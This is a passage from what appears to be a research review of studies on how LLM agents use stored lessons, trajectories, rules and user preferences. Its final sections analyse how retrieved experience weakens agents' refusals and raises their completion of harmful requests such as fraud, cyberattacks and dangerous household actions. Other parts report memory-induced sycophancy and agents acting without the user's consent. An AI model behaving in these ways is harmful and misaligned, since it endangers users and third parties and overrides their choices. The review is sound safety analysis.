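Several features of the measurement weaken this conclusion. The full calculation needs too much memory for long prompts, so the team used an approximation based on how sensitive the error is to each token's embedding. They averaged over all the tokens in a section, which gives a low score to a long list of tips even if one of them is decisive. They also examined only the last prompt before the agent's final action. If a lesson led the agent to look in the fridge first, the record of the current attempt includes that visit by the final step, and the measure attributes the lesson's influence to that record.

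When the researchers deleted the lessons but left the heading, the score for that section rose in the early and middle layers. An empty section contains no advice, so a high score does not by itself mean that the model is using advice.

#### Tasks the model can do anyway

The third explanation is that stored experience adds little when a model already has the knowledge it needs. Zhao and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. With ExpeL, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 48 of 100 on MuSiQue. After the interventions, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second. Altering trajectories had as little effect as altering lessons, so even if these results are exact, they don't show that the model disregards lessons in particular.

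The samples are also too small to reveal modest effects. The standard error of a score of 62 per cent on 100 questions is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points. If the answers in two conditions varied independently, detecting a 5-point change reliably would take about 1,500 questions per condition. Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the noise, but by how much depends on how many individual answers changed, and the paper reports only totals. A score that moves from 62 to 64 could mean two new correct answers, or twelve gained and ten lost.

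Qwen3-14B's results on MuSiQue give an idea of the noise. The model scored 34 with empty lessons and 44 with lessons made up of symbols. Neither version contained any advice, so the 10-point gap came from either formatting or chance.

### Random rules and expert rules

The ReasoningBank result suggests that stored text may help regardless of what it says. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Guardrails Beat Guidance*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about always-loaded rule files for coding agents. They collected 679 such files from GitHub, containing 25,532 rules after cleaning, and tested different sets of rules with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6.

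The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. To save money and find cases where rules could make a difference, the researchers ran the agent three times on every task without rules and kept the 58 tasks it solved once or twice. On these, the agent solved 50.0 per cent without rules and 63.8 per cent with either rules chosen by experts or files picked at random. Rules written for the wrong kind of programming gave 58.6 per cent, slightly more than the 56.9 per cent for rules of the right kind. The researchers propose that any sensible set of instructions primes the agent to work more carefully.

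The gain of 13.8 points amounts to only eight tasks, and none of the seven sets of rules did significantly better than no rules on its own. The researchers rely instead on all seven scoring higher, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if each had an independent, even chance of doing so. But the comparisons weren't independent, because they all used the same single run without rules. If that run scored low by chance, every set of rules would look helpful. Zhao's question-answering results show how easily this can happen, because all seven interventions scored above the unaltered version on one set of questions and below it on the other.

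The baseline score was probably low by chance. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the average over three runs without rules was 60.3 per cent. Against that average, the random and expert rules gained only 3.5 points, and four of the other five sets did slightly worse than no rules. The study is therefore weak evidence that the content of rules doesn't matter, because it hardly establishes that the rules helped at all.

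The second experiment varied the number of general rules in the prompt at once from 0 to 50. Average success stayed between 59 and 67 per cent, with no steady rise or fall as rules were added. The researchers suggest that the effects of individual rules partly cancel out. This result bears on the accumulation premise in the safety argument, but pass rates can't show whether the agent's habits changed in other ways, and a mixture of unrelated rules is less likely to build up a tendency than fifty rules that all encourage the same thing.

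The paper's title comes from a test of 18 expert rules on 35 tasks. The researchers removed one rule at a time and counted it as helpful if the pass rate fell by more than 5 points (at least two tasks), or harmful if it rose by that much. Three rules were helpful, all of them prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Four were harmful, all of them positive instructions, such as "follow code style". The other 11 made little difference.

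This pattern is suggestive at best. It disappears if the threshold for a real effect is 10 points, and without a threshold the difference between the two types of rule is not statistically significant. The prohibition on installing new dependencies appeared helpful in this test, but when the agent had that rule alone, it failed 4 of 17 tasks it had previously solved. About two such failures would be expected by chance.

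The largest effect challenges the idea that content is unimportant. The agent's solve rate was 20 percentage points lower without the rule against refactoring unrelated code, even though the other 17 rules were still in the prompt. If the effect is real, this rule helped in a way that the presence of other instructions did not. The effect would not remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules, so Zhang and colleagues rightly avoid relying on it alone.

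### When the content clearly matters

Other experiments have found large effects from particular pieces of stored text. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote memory files about what they learned. One goal was to build as many towers as possible. The world contained only enough blocks for two, but an agent could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter it. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals didn't change.

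Removing one item from a lesson and measuring the behaviour it should affect is a more precise test than filling the lesson with symbols. The test covers one technique and one agent, but its result is hard to explain as a general effect of having notes in the prompt.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compares useful skills with toxic ones, which GPT-5.5 wrote in pairs with the same intended scope. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 per cent of the time without skills, 40 per cent with the useful ones and 20 per cent with the toxic ones. The 20-point difference between the useful and toxic skills suggests that their content mattered, since both were meant for the same situations. However, the toxic skills did little worse than no skills at all, which gives some support to doubts about how much content matters. The sample is also small, and the paper has no estimates of uncertainty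 for these figures.

For trajectories, *Experience Rot* (2026) provides the clearest evidence, because it measures an action as well as success. The researchers gave agents an outdated record of an earlier task. In one version of the record, the earlier agent saved something, such as a calendar event, and then read it back to check it. In the other version, it stopped after saving. Agents that had seen the check read back their own first entry 84 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for those that hadn't. This large difference fits agents' tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

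These results suggest that a lesson's content matters most when it supplies something the model needs and lacks. A model can't predict that rocks in a particular simulation turn into blocks. Its training has probably already taught it to handle edge cases, so a rule telling it to do so adds little. This would also explain why GPT-4o gained so much from a stored program for the Game of 24.

Advice that bears on values doesn't fit clearly into either group. Advice to hide mistakes from a user, for example, would give a model no new knowledge but would recommend a choice it doesn't normally make. The faithfulness experiments didn't include such advice, so an agent's low sensitivity to tips about web pages doesn't show that it would be equally insensitive to advice about values.

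### Training models to use what they retrieve

Even if current agents make poor use of lessons, later ones may do better, because most of the models in these experiments had no specific training in using a library. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training helps, using raw trajectories.

The researchers divided the task types in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld into easy and hard ones and trained small models only on the easy ones. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Some models trained without stored experience, while others always had two retrieved trajectories in the prompt. The researchers then tested the models on the hard types, with a library that contained trajectories from those types. The table gives the percentage of hard ALFWorld tasks completed.

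| Model | Retrieval only, no training | Training only, no retrieval | Ordinary training, retrieval added at the test | Training with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

The important comparison is between the last two columns, because in both cases the models had trained on the same easy tasks and could read the same library at the test. Practice in using retrieved trajectories raised success by about 20 points for three models and by 70 for Gemma. In ScienceWorld, three models gained 6 to 17 points from the same practice, while Gemma stayed at about 6 per cent with every method.

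The trained models didn't need perfect examples. Ministral kept much of the benefit when the library held only five trajectories for each hard task type, or when a stronger language model produced the trajectories instead of a scripted expert. In ALFWorld, Ministral failed all 61 hard tasks on a first attempt without retrieval. Putting those failed attempts in the prompt helped it substantially on a second try. In ScienceWorld, seeing its own attempts made it do worse.

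For a skeptic, the main limitation of this study is that its library held complete trajectories, which agents already use relatively well, so the study doesn't show that training can make agents equally responsive to lessons. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and worked in two text environments with a library that stayed fixed throughout. Ferraz and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to systems that summarise experience and keep rewriting it.

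*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studies something closer to lessons, which is notes that agents write for themselves. The agents' tasks are too long for the context window, so the system periodically clears the context and the agent continues from its saved notes. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve how agents use these notes. They then altered the notes of trained agents whose context had just been cleared. Erasing the notes lowered average success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5.

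These agents clearly depended on the content of their notes. But notes written partway through a task record what the agent has found and what remains to be done, and it could hardly continue without that information. An agent needs a lesson from an earlier task less, so the lesson's influence may be weaker even in a trained agent.

Methods other than training can also increase the use of experience. Zhao's group followed its study of faithfulness with *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), which proposes ExpWeaver. Most systems put retrieved experience in the prompt at the start, but ExpWeaver lets the agent call on experience while reasoning about its next step, and only when it needs help. A lesson retrieved at the moment of decision would have less to compete with than one read twenty steps earlier.

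Developers have good commercial reasons to pursue both approaches, because unused memory wastes money. A model that has learned to use its library would still have fixed weights after release, so the skeptical thesis would apply to it, but P(U | W, R) would be higher. Each lesson that reached its prompt would be more likely to affect its behaviour, including bad lessons unless the training also taught it which advice to reject.

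## Stored preferences against default habits and the task at hand

An agent can retrieve the right memory, repeat it correctly when asked, and still act as if it weren't there. The agent may have failed to use the memory, or something else may have overridden it before the agent acted. Most experiments relevant to this distinction test a user's preferences rather than lessons the agent wrote for itself, because preferences are easier to score. For example, a researcher who gives an invented user a pollen allergy knows that a good picnic plan should account for it.

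### Recalling a preference and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested each of 1,000 preferences twice. The Know test asks about the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test gives the agent a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The preferences belonged to 50 invented users, who had stated them outright, mentioned them in passing or only given clues in earlier conversations. The main measure is the share of remembered preferences that the agent also acts on:

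utilisation rate = N(passes both tests) / N(passes the Know test)

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole conversation history in its prompt, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, averaged over the three ways users expressed them. Weaker models did much worse. When users had stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0 per cent of them but acted on only 37.9 per cent of those.

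GPT-4o-mini's average rate was 16.3 per cent with the full conversation history in its prompt, about 30,000 tokens per user. It rose to 54.6 per cent with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves them later. Condensed text therefore worked better than the raw record, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found with agents' trajectories. One plausible reason is that a trajectory shows an agent what to do, whereas a chat about polishing an email may only hint at an allergy.

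Health preferences had the lowest utilisation rates, followed by preferences about therapy and emotions, even though the systems recalled this second group best. Feng and colleagues suggest that choosing a picnic site to suit an allergy takes more reasoning than choosing a restaurant to suit a favourite cuisine. The scoring may also contribute, because a reply passed the Act test only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's reply without memory. If a model already includes allergy tablets in a picnic list it writes without memory, memory has less room to improve the list.

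A follow-up experiment shows that much of this gap has little to do with overriding. The researchers took the 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test, and reran the Act test with the original conversation in the prompt. If that failed, they tried again with the preference stated in one plain sentence. The conversation was enough in 30.7 per cent of cases and the plain sentence in another 53.0 per cent, while 16.2 per cent still failed. A question about allergies retrieves a stored allergy, but a request for a picnic plan may not, so passing the Know test doesn't guarantee that the preference is in the prompt during the Act test.

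The remaining failures are about 117 of the roughly 1,800 preferences the system had recalled, or 6 to 7 per cent. This slightly understates the failure rate, because the failed cases got extra attempts and the successful ones weren't retested. The result still counts against the skeptic, because a fairly weak model nearly always acted on a relevant preference once the prompt stated it plainly.

### Three reasons for not acting

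Suppose a user has told a shopping agent to ask before buying anything, and the agent buys a kettle without asking. It may have lost track of the rule after twenty pages of search results. It may have a trained habit of finishing tasks without asking. Or it may have interpreted the rule as covering only expensive purchases.

These explanations predict different behavior. If the agent forgot the rule, repeating it just before the purchase should help. If the agent followed its default habit, it should behave much as it does with no memory, even when the rule has just been repeated. If the agent made a judgment, its compliance should vary with the reasons for and against the rule. For example, it might buy a 14-dollar kettle without asking but ask before buying a 900-dollar fridge.

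Why an agent ignores a lesson also matters when the lesson is unwanted. Forgetting gives little lasting protection, because better software can remind the agent. A trained habit protects only against lessons that oppose it. Good judgment would be the best protection, because it would remove bad lessons and keep useful ones.

### Rules that get lost during a task

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents forget a user's real corrections. They collected two months of one user's transcripts, found 142 cases in which an agent had violated the user's preferences, and turned 19 of them into test tasks with 29 checks. One rule was to remove temporary files before finishing. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

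| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| All 29 rules in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria and a checker | 70.1% |

Plain text raised compliance by about 23 points, but agents still violated nearly half of the preferences. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the list's length was probably not the problem. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan but never followed it, which looks like forgetting. In others, it recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task, which looks more like habit or judgment.

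The last condition changed two things at once. It stated when each rule applied and what counted as following it, and it had a checker compare the agent's work with those criteria. Also, 29 checks from one user can't support a general estimate of how often agents comply.

A larger experiment better separates the effects of the system's parts. Simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the resulting rules and tested the agents on new tasks. On ClawArena, a benchmark where the information available to the agent keeps changing, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory violated at least one preference in every round. Putting all the learned rules in the prompt as text reduced this to 58.7 per cent of rounds, and including only the relevant rules reduced it to 55.5 per cent. The full system, which also checks the agent's actions and drafts and can demand revisions,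 reduced it to 39.2 per cent. On travel-planning tasks, the text alone reduced violations from 56.2 to 16.9 per cent, and the rest of the system removed only about 4 points more.

These results contradict any general claim that agents disregard condensed text. They are weaker evidence about why agents break rules, because a checker that rejects an agent's draft can correct the violation whether the agent forgot the rule, acted out of habit or decided to ignore it. A cleaner test would repeat the rule late in the task without saying whether the agent had broken it. If agents then complied as often as they do with the checker, forgetting would be the likely cause. Zhao's attention measurements are consistent with forgetting but too crude to confirm it.

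### Habits that survive a clear instruction

The best evidence for default habits comes from an experiment that separates choosing a preference from carrying it out. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users with different preferences for how an assistant should behave. A user might want short answers at work and detailed ones at home, or want the agent to ask before acting. At each test, the agent must first name a setting, such as "Terse", and then write its reply or act.

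In one condition, the researchers put the correct setting and its definition in the prompt. The agents then named the right setting almost every time, but some of their replies didn't match it. For the five hardest settings, correct choices rose from 33 to 96 per cent, while the share of replies that a judge rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for following the preference rose only from 24 to 59 per cent.

In one example, an agent selected "Hide" for its reasoning and then wrote a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Such lapses probably come from a habit that the instruction weakened but didn't remove. Forgetting is unlikely, because the test was short and the agent had just named the setting. The agent is also unlikely to have decided that the preference didn't apply, since it had chosen to apply it.

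The failures also matched two well-known tendencies of language models without memory, which are to say too much and to ask too little. Three of the five settings required the agent to hide its reasoning, be terse or offer few options. The other two required it to ask the user for information in a particular way, and agents mostly asked too little and guessed the missing facts.

However, Li and colleagues picked these five settings because they had the lowest pass rates, so the effect is easy to overstate. For the other 25, 95 per cent of replies were good once the agent had chosen correctly. Even among the hardest five, the share of well-rated replies more than doubled. Most stored preferences about an agent's manner can therefore change its behaviour if they appear clearly in the prompt.

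In ordinary use, stored preferences often didn't reach the agent's prompt. Agents chose the right setting 49.6 per cent of the time with no memory and about 50 per cent with any of three retrieval systems. In a sample of the prompts from those systems, only 7 of 334 contained a preference that applied, so these scores are almost no evidence of whether habits override memory. In cases where a preference differed between work and home or had changed over time, most wrong choices matched the model's choice without memory. That fits the habit explanation, but each attribute had only about two settings, so a wrong choice would often match the default anyway.

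### Setting a lesson aside for a reason

An experiment can show that an agent is using judgment only if it varies the reasons for following a lesson. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, a study of lessons that agents write from their own trajectories. Their system, WikiTrace, puts every lesson in the prompt and links each one to a record of the attempt it came from. The agent can open the record when a lesson seems doubtful, conflicts with another or lacks a detail. A comparison agent gets the same lessons without the records.

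In eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 per cent without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both the lessons and the records. In one case from a Minecraft crafting game, a lesson drawn from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with access to the records opened the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked and used it. The comparison agent followed the wrong lesson and failed.

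An AI judge read the agents' reasoning around such look-ups in three of the simulated environments. In 24 per cent of the runs with a look-up, the record led the agent to revise a lesson, and in another 14 per cent it supplied a detail the lesson had left out. In half, it didn't change the plan. Wrong or misapplied lessons accounted for 13 failures on normally easy tasks when agents had the records and 26 when they didn't.

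Access to evidence made agents more selective about which lessons they followed, as good judgment should. However, the prompt told them when to check, and the judge saw only the reasons the agents wrote down. It is therefore hard to tell how often an agent would question a lesson without prompting, or whether its stated doubts actually caused its choice.

Without the records, agents often followed bad lessons. Across five memory methods, the judge examined 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It traced 52 per cent to a lesson or other stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task.

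The other 48 per cent had no visible link to memory, and many probably happened by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the tasks it usually solved, compared with 6.5 per cent when it had the lessons alone. The lessons caused some failures but made the agent more reliable overall.

The same experiment also provides some of the strongest evidence that self-written lessons can change results. With GLM-5.3-flash, success on crafting unfamiliar items rose from 55.3 per cent without memory to 87.7 per cent with lessons alone. No condition replaced the lessons with irrelevant text, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depended on their content. But the game has its own rules and command formats, which a model is unlikely to know.

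### Whether reasoning models rely less on the prompt

A model that reasons at length before answering might need fewer hints and be quicker to dismiss bad ones. Research on worked examples in prompts gives this idea mixed support. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested recent open models on two sets of maths problems. Worked solutions did not improve the models' reasoning and mainly helped them format answers as expected. The models tended to ignore the content of the solutions, even those written by a more advanced model.

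In two tests, examples affected how well reasoning models performed. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), worked examples lowered scores on competition maths and difficult science questions, even though the researchers had retrieved examples relevant to each problem. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), a single example gave most of DeepSeek's reasoning models their best or nearly best score on AIME, a maths competition, while two or three often made them worse. AIME has only 30 questions, so a few answers could change this pattern.

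None of this shows that reasoning models reject advice on its merits. Ignoring a worked solution is sensible if the model can already solve the problem, and a lower score may mean that the model followed the example too closely or that the extra text distracted it. Worked examples are also more like trajectories than like short lessons.

Studies of factual conflict test the competition between prompt and training more directly, by giving a model a passage that contradicts something it learned in training and checking which source its answer follows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that the better known a fact was, the less often all five models followed a passage that contradicted it. A Llama model followed the passage 84.6 per cent of the time when its trained knowledge was weakest and 53.8 per cent when that knowledge was strongest.

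This pattern could reflect either habit or judgment, since a careful reader would also need more persuasion to give up a well-known fact than an obscure one. *Task Matters* (2025) helps separate the two by changing what the task requires. When models had to answer from a passage regardless of their trained knowledge, they still did worse if the passage contradicted that knowledge. GPT-5.2 dropped about 31 points with the least plausible passages. Because the trained knowledge interfered with the task, this result looks like habit.

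When models had to answer from their own knowledge, passages that contradicted it also pulled them towards wrong answers, and more plausible passages did more harm. Conflicts had no such effect on tasks that required no factual knowledge. A lesson that contradicts something the model learned well should therefore have less influence than one about an unfamiliar website, and a plausible bad lesson should be harder to resist than an absurd one.

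### Memory that intrudes

Stored text often affects tasks where it doesn't belong, so trained habits don't always override it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's remembered beliefs and tastes distort an agent's answers. In one example, a user mentions being taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks a neutral question about it. The memory is relevant to the topic but isn't evidence that the claim is true.

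DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 per cent of such factual questions correctly without memory. With seven different memory systems, its accuracy fell to between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent, and more of its answers agreed with the user's mistaken belief. When a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was tested with three of the memory systems, 61 to 62 per cent of all its errors in the benchmark occurred even though the relevant memory was in the prompt.

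A general warning to use memory only when appropriate didn't make the agents better at judging when to use it. The warning raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 31.6 points when the whole conversation was in the prompt and the user's preference conflicted with the evidence, but lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the agent should use the preference. It seems to have made the model rely less on memory whether or not the preference was relevant. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered the average score in all four memory setups for which Xiang and colleagues report it.

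In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act on arrangements the user never agreed to. For example, an assistant proposes to decline all future sales pitches. In one version of the history the user accepts, and in another the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

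Across four models and four memory systems, agents got both cases right at most 23 per cent of the time. An agent that always asks would also fail this test, so the score alone doesn't prove that memory caused the errors. A better measure is how much more often agents carried out an action when the assistant's proposal had been ignored than when the assistant had never proposed it. The difference was 9 to 38 points, depending on the model and memory system. When users had accepted an arrangement only for certain situations, agents acted correctly both inside and outside those limits in no more than 38 per cent of cases with these memory systems, and 43 per cent with the full history.

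In the experiment, turning on DeepSeek's reasoning helped more when the prompt stated whether the user had accepted each proposal. With that information, reasoning raised the share of pairs the model got right from 43 to 73 per cent, compared with a rise from 6 to 16 per cent with the raw conversations. The model could judge its memories much better when it knew what the user had accepted, but most memory systems don't store this reliably.

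*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a related error in which agents turn a user's one-time request into a standing rule. Its tests load the memory automatically and use only tasks outside the memory's proper scope, so they show that the error can happen but not how common it is. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, an always-loaded memory file raised agents' overall accuracy in choosing settings to 59.2 per cent. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, agents applied one setting to both contexts in 26.9 per cent of cases.

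Overuse and neglect may have a common cause. Agents neglected preferences that required them to say less or ask more, and they overused memories that let them agree with the user or act without asking. Both patterns match tendencies that many models already have. If those tendencies are the cause, a stored lesson will have more influence when it reinforces one of them. Agents might therefore follow a lesson to go ahead without confirmation more readily than the customer-service lesson about not mentioning refund deadlines, which goes against the habit of over-explaining.

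### How far this applies to self-written lessons

Agents are probably less likely to follow a lesson from their own notes than to follow a user's preference. Models learn in training to do what users ask, whereas ReasoningBank's prompt instructs the agent to decide whether each lesson is relevant.

Other differences point the opposite way. Following a preference often takes effort and does nothing for the task, which gives the agent a reason to treat it as secondary. A lesson is meant to help the agent succeed, so it competes less with the task. An agent can also check a lesson against what happens, as the agents with linked records did, but it can't find out by experiment whether a user prefers short answers. The two-thirds figure from *Know It, Act on It* therefore can't be used as an estimate for lessons, or even as an upper limit.

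The evidence about habits and scope should carry over better. A tendency to over-explain doesn't depend on who wrote the instruction to be brief, and a rule without its conditions can be misapplied no matter who wrote it. The spread from work to home came from an always-loaded file, but memories also interfered with answers to factual questions in MemSyco-Bench, where the memory systems retrieved items as needed.

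An agent can also mistakenly store its own proposal as information from the user, then treat it in a later run as something the user wanted. Chen and colleagues examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after users ignored the assistant's proposals. Of the proposals that the agents kept, 86 to 100 per cent appeared in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user.

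An experiment could measure the label's effect directly by storing the same sentence under two labels, "the user prefers this" and "a lesson from an earlier task", and comparing how often agents follow it. If the label makes a large difference, a memory system that loses track of where its entries came from could greatly increase the influence of an agent's own bad advice.

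## Retrieved experience against trained refusals

Developers deliberately train models to refuse requests for help with fraud, hacking and other harm. The safety worry depends partly on whether those refusals hold when an agent's own stored experience favors complying. Even experience from harmless tasks can favor complying, because a library built from ordinary tasks mostly records requests the agent carried out and contains hardly any refusals.

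### Harmless experience, harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* measured how a library of past experience affects seven models. The agents first collected experience only from harmless tasks, storing it either as routines with Agent Workflow Memory or as lessons with ReasoningBank. They then received harmful requests with three retrieved items in the prompt.

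The requests came from three benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 requests for web-browsing agents, including fraud and cyberattacks. The researchers also used 657 web tasks from Agent-SafetyBench and 269 dangerous household instructions from SafeAgentBench, such as lighting a candle and putting it in a cabinet. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the agent carried out (the attack success rate), first without memory and then with the routines.

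| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
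| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

ReasoningBank's lessons had similar effects. On BrowserART, GPT-4o went from 37 to 51 per cent and Claude from 17 to 22.

The paper's table also gives each change as a relative increase, which makes it look large. Claude's rise from 17 to 23, for example, is a 35 per cent increase. But Claude still left 77 of the 100 requests undone with memory, compared with 83 without it, so most outcomes stayed the same. Averaged over the seven models, the rise was about 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench.

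However, the attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons. Each model had its own baseline, unlike the seven sets of rules in the study of rule files for coding agents, which shared one unlucky baseline. If the library had no effect and the models' chance errors were independent, the rate on BrowserART would rise for all seven models less than 1 per cent of the time.

The result for any one model is less certain. Three annotators examined the cases in which ReasoningBank's lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Their percentages work out to 20 such cases for GPT-4o on BrowserART and 11 for Claude. Since the total number of unsafe responses rose by only 14 for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude, about six cases must have gone from unsafe to safe for each model. If the lessons had no effect, a split as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about 1% of the time, but one as uneven as 11 to 6 would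 occur about a third of the time. The evidence of a decline in safety is strong for the models as a group but weak for Claude alone on this benchmark.

### Refusing and failing

The attack success rate counts every harmful request that the agent didn't carry out as a safe outcome, whether the agent refused or tried and failed. Without memory, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had the lowest attack success rate on SafeAgentBench and Claude had the highest. On BrowserART, the order was reversed. Qwen3-8B is unlikely to be more careful than Claude on SafeAgentBench's household tasks, so it probably failed at more of them.

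Experience that makes an agent better at its job can therefore raise the attack success rate without weakening any refusals. In the household tests, annotators attributed 18 to 39 per cent of the safe-to-unsafe changes to "format recovery", meaning that memory had mainly helped the agent produce a plan in the required format. Claude had the highest share. In one such case, the task was to throw an egg, and the agent with memory planned to find the egg, climb onto the kitchen island and throw it.

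On BrowserART, format recovery accounted for at most 17 per cent of the changes. But an agent that gets better at finding buttons and filling in forms will also complete more of the harmful tasks, and the annotators' other categories don't separate greater skill from greater willingness.

Counting refusals separately avoids this problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did so for one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, used the model to fix software bugs for three rounds. When then asked for harmful programs, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without memory and 54.4 per cent with its strategies in the prompt.

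This is much better evidence that stored advice can weaken refusals themselves. The attack success rate rose by less than refusals fell, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because in a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. An evaluation that measured only completed harm would have missed more than half of the drop in refusals.

### A push to act

Advice about household chores can make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* proposes that this happens because the lessons make the agent more inclined to act in general. They describe how to carry out a task and almost never when to decline one.

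In the candle example, one retrieved lesson was to identify and activate key components, such as lighting. The agent said this was relevant because the candle had to be turned on, and then planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. The researchers call this sensitive execution, because the lesson concerns an action that is harmless in most places but dangerous in some.

In another case, the task was to open a cabinet and break a window. The lessons advised the agent to look for intermediate objects, follow a sequence of steps and use its knowledge of the room's layout. The agent discussed how each piece of advice would help, then planned to break the window. The annotators labelled this "standard execution", meaning that a general procedure had helped the agent do something it should have refused. These two categories accounted for most of the changes they examined.

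The explanation is plausible, but the annotation doesn't test it well. The annotators had to choose one of three causes, all of which lay in the retrieved experience. They had no category for chance, even though the ReasoningBank agents sampled their responses with some randomness and several cases changed in the safe direction. It would help to have annotators compare pairs of responses without knowing which one came from the agent with memory, and judge whether either agent had considered refusing.

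The researchers also varied the number of retrieved lessons. With GPT-4o on Agent-SafetyBench, retrieving more lessons led to more unsafe behaviour throughout the run. In the household tests, Qwen3-14B was consistently less safe with seven or nine lessons than with one or three. These results fit the idea that each added lesson makes the agent less safe, and they mean that a developer can limit the effect by retrieving fewer lessons.

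In the shorter runs, attack success rose early and then stayed high. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent. That increase is about 20 of the 657 test cases, from one run of one model, so it only weakly supports the paper's claim that safety keeps declining. It does suggest that the agent doesn't return to its original level of safety by itself.

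### What stored refusals do

A deployed agent will also receive some harmful requests, and its library will record how it responded. To imitate this, the researchers mixed experience from 50 harmful tasks into the harmless experience. In one version the agent had refused all the harmful tasks, in another it had carried them out, and a third contained both kinds of record.

Records of harmful tasks that the agent had completed made it even less safe. But records of refusals kept the attack success rate down, even when the library also contained completed harmful tasks. If a well-trained model starts by refusing most harmful requests, its own refusals would therefore help protect it.

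Agents with stored refusals were better protected but completed fewer harmless tasks. The researchers interpret this as over-refusal, which is the natural explanation, but the success rate on harmless tasks doesn't distinguish tasks the agent refused from tasks it tried and failed. The attack success rate has the same weakness.

### A missing control

To test whether a longer prompt alone made agents less safe, the researchers removed the lessons and expanded the system instruction until the prompt was as long as before. GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART fell from 51 per cent with lessons to 38 per cent, close to the 37 per cent without memory. Claude's returned to 17 per cent. The results on SafeAgentBench were similar, so prompt length is not the cause.

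The paper also concludes that the content of the lessons is responsible. The control can't show this, because it changed that content and also removed the text that introduced the lessons. In the household prompts, ReasoningBank's usual request to discuss each item ended with "and then take action", and the expanded instruction contained nothing similar. An agent that has just explained how three pieces of advice will help with a task is already partway to doing it.

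A better control would keep the introduction and replace the lessons with symbols, as the same research group did in its study of faithfulness. In that study, replacing the lessons hardly affected ReasoningBank's success on ordinary tasks. It is therefore unclear how lessons with so little effect on success can make an agent noticeably less safe.

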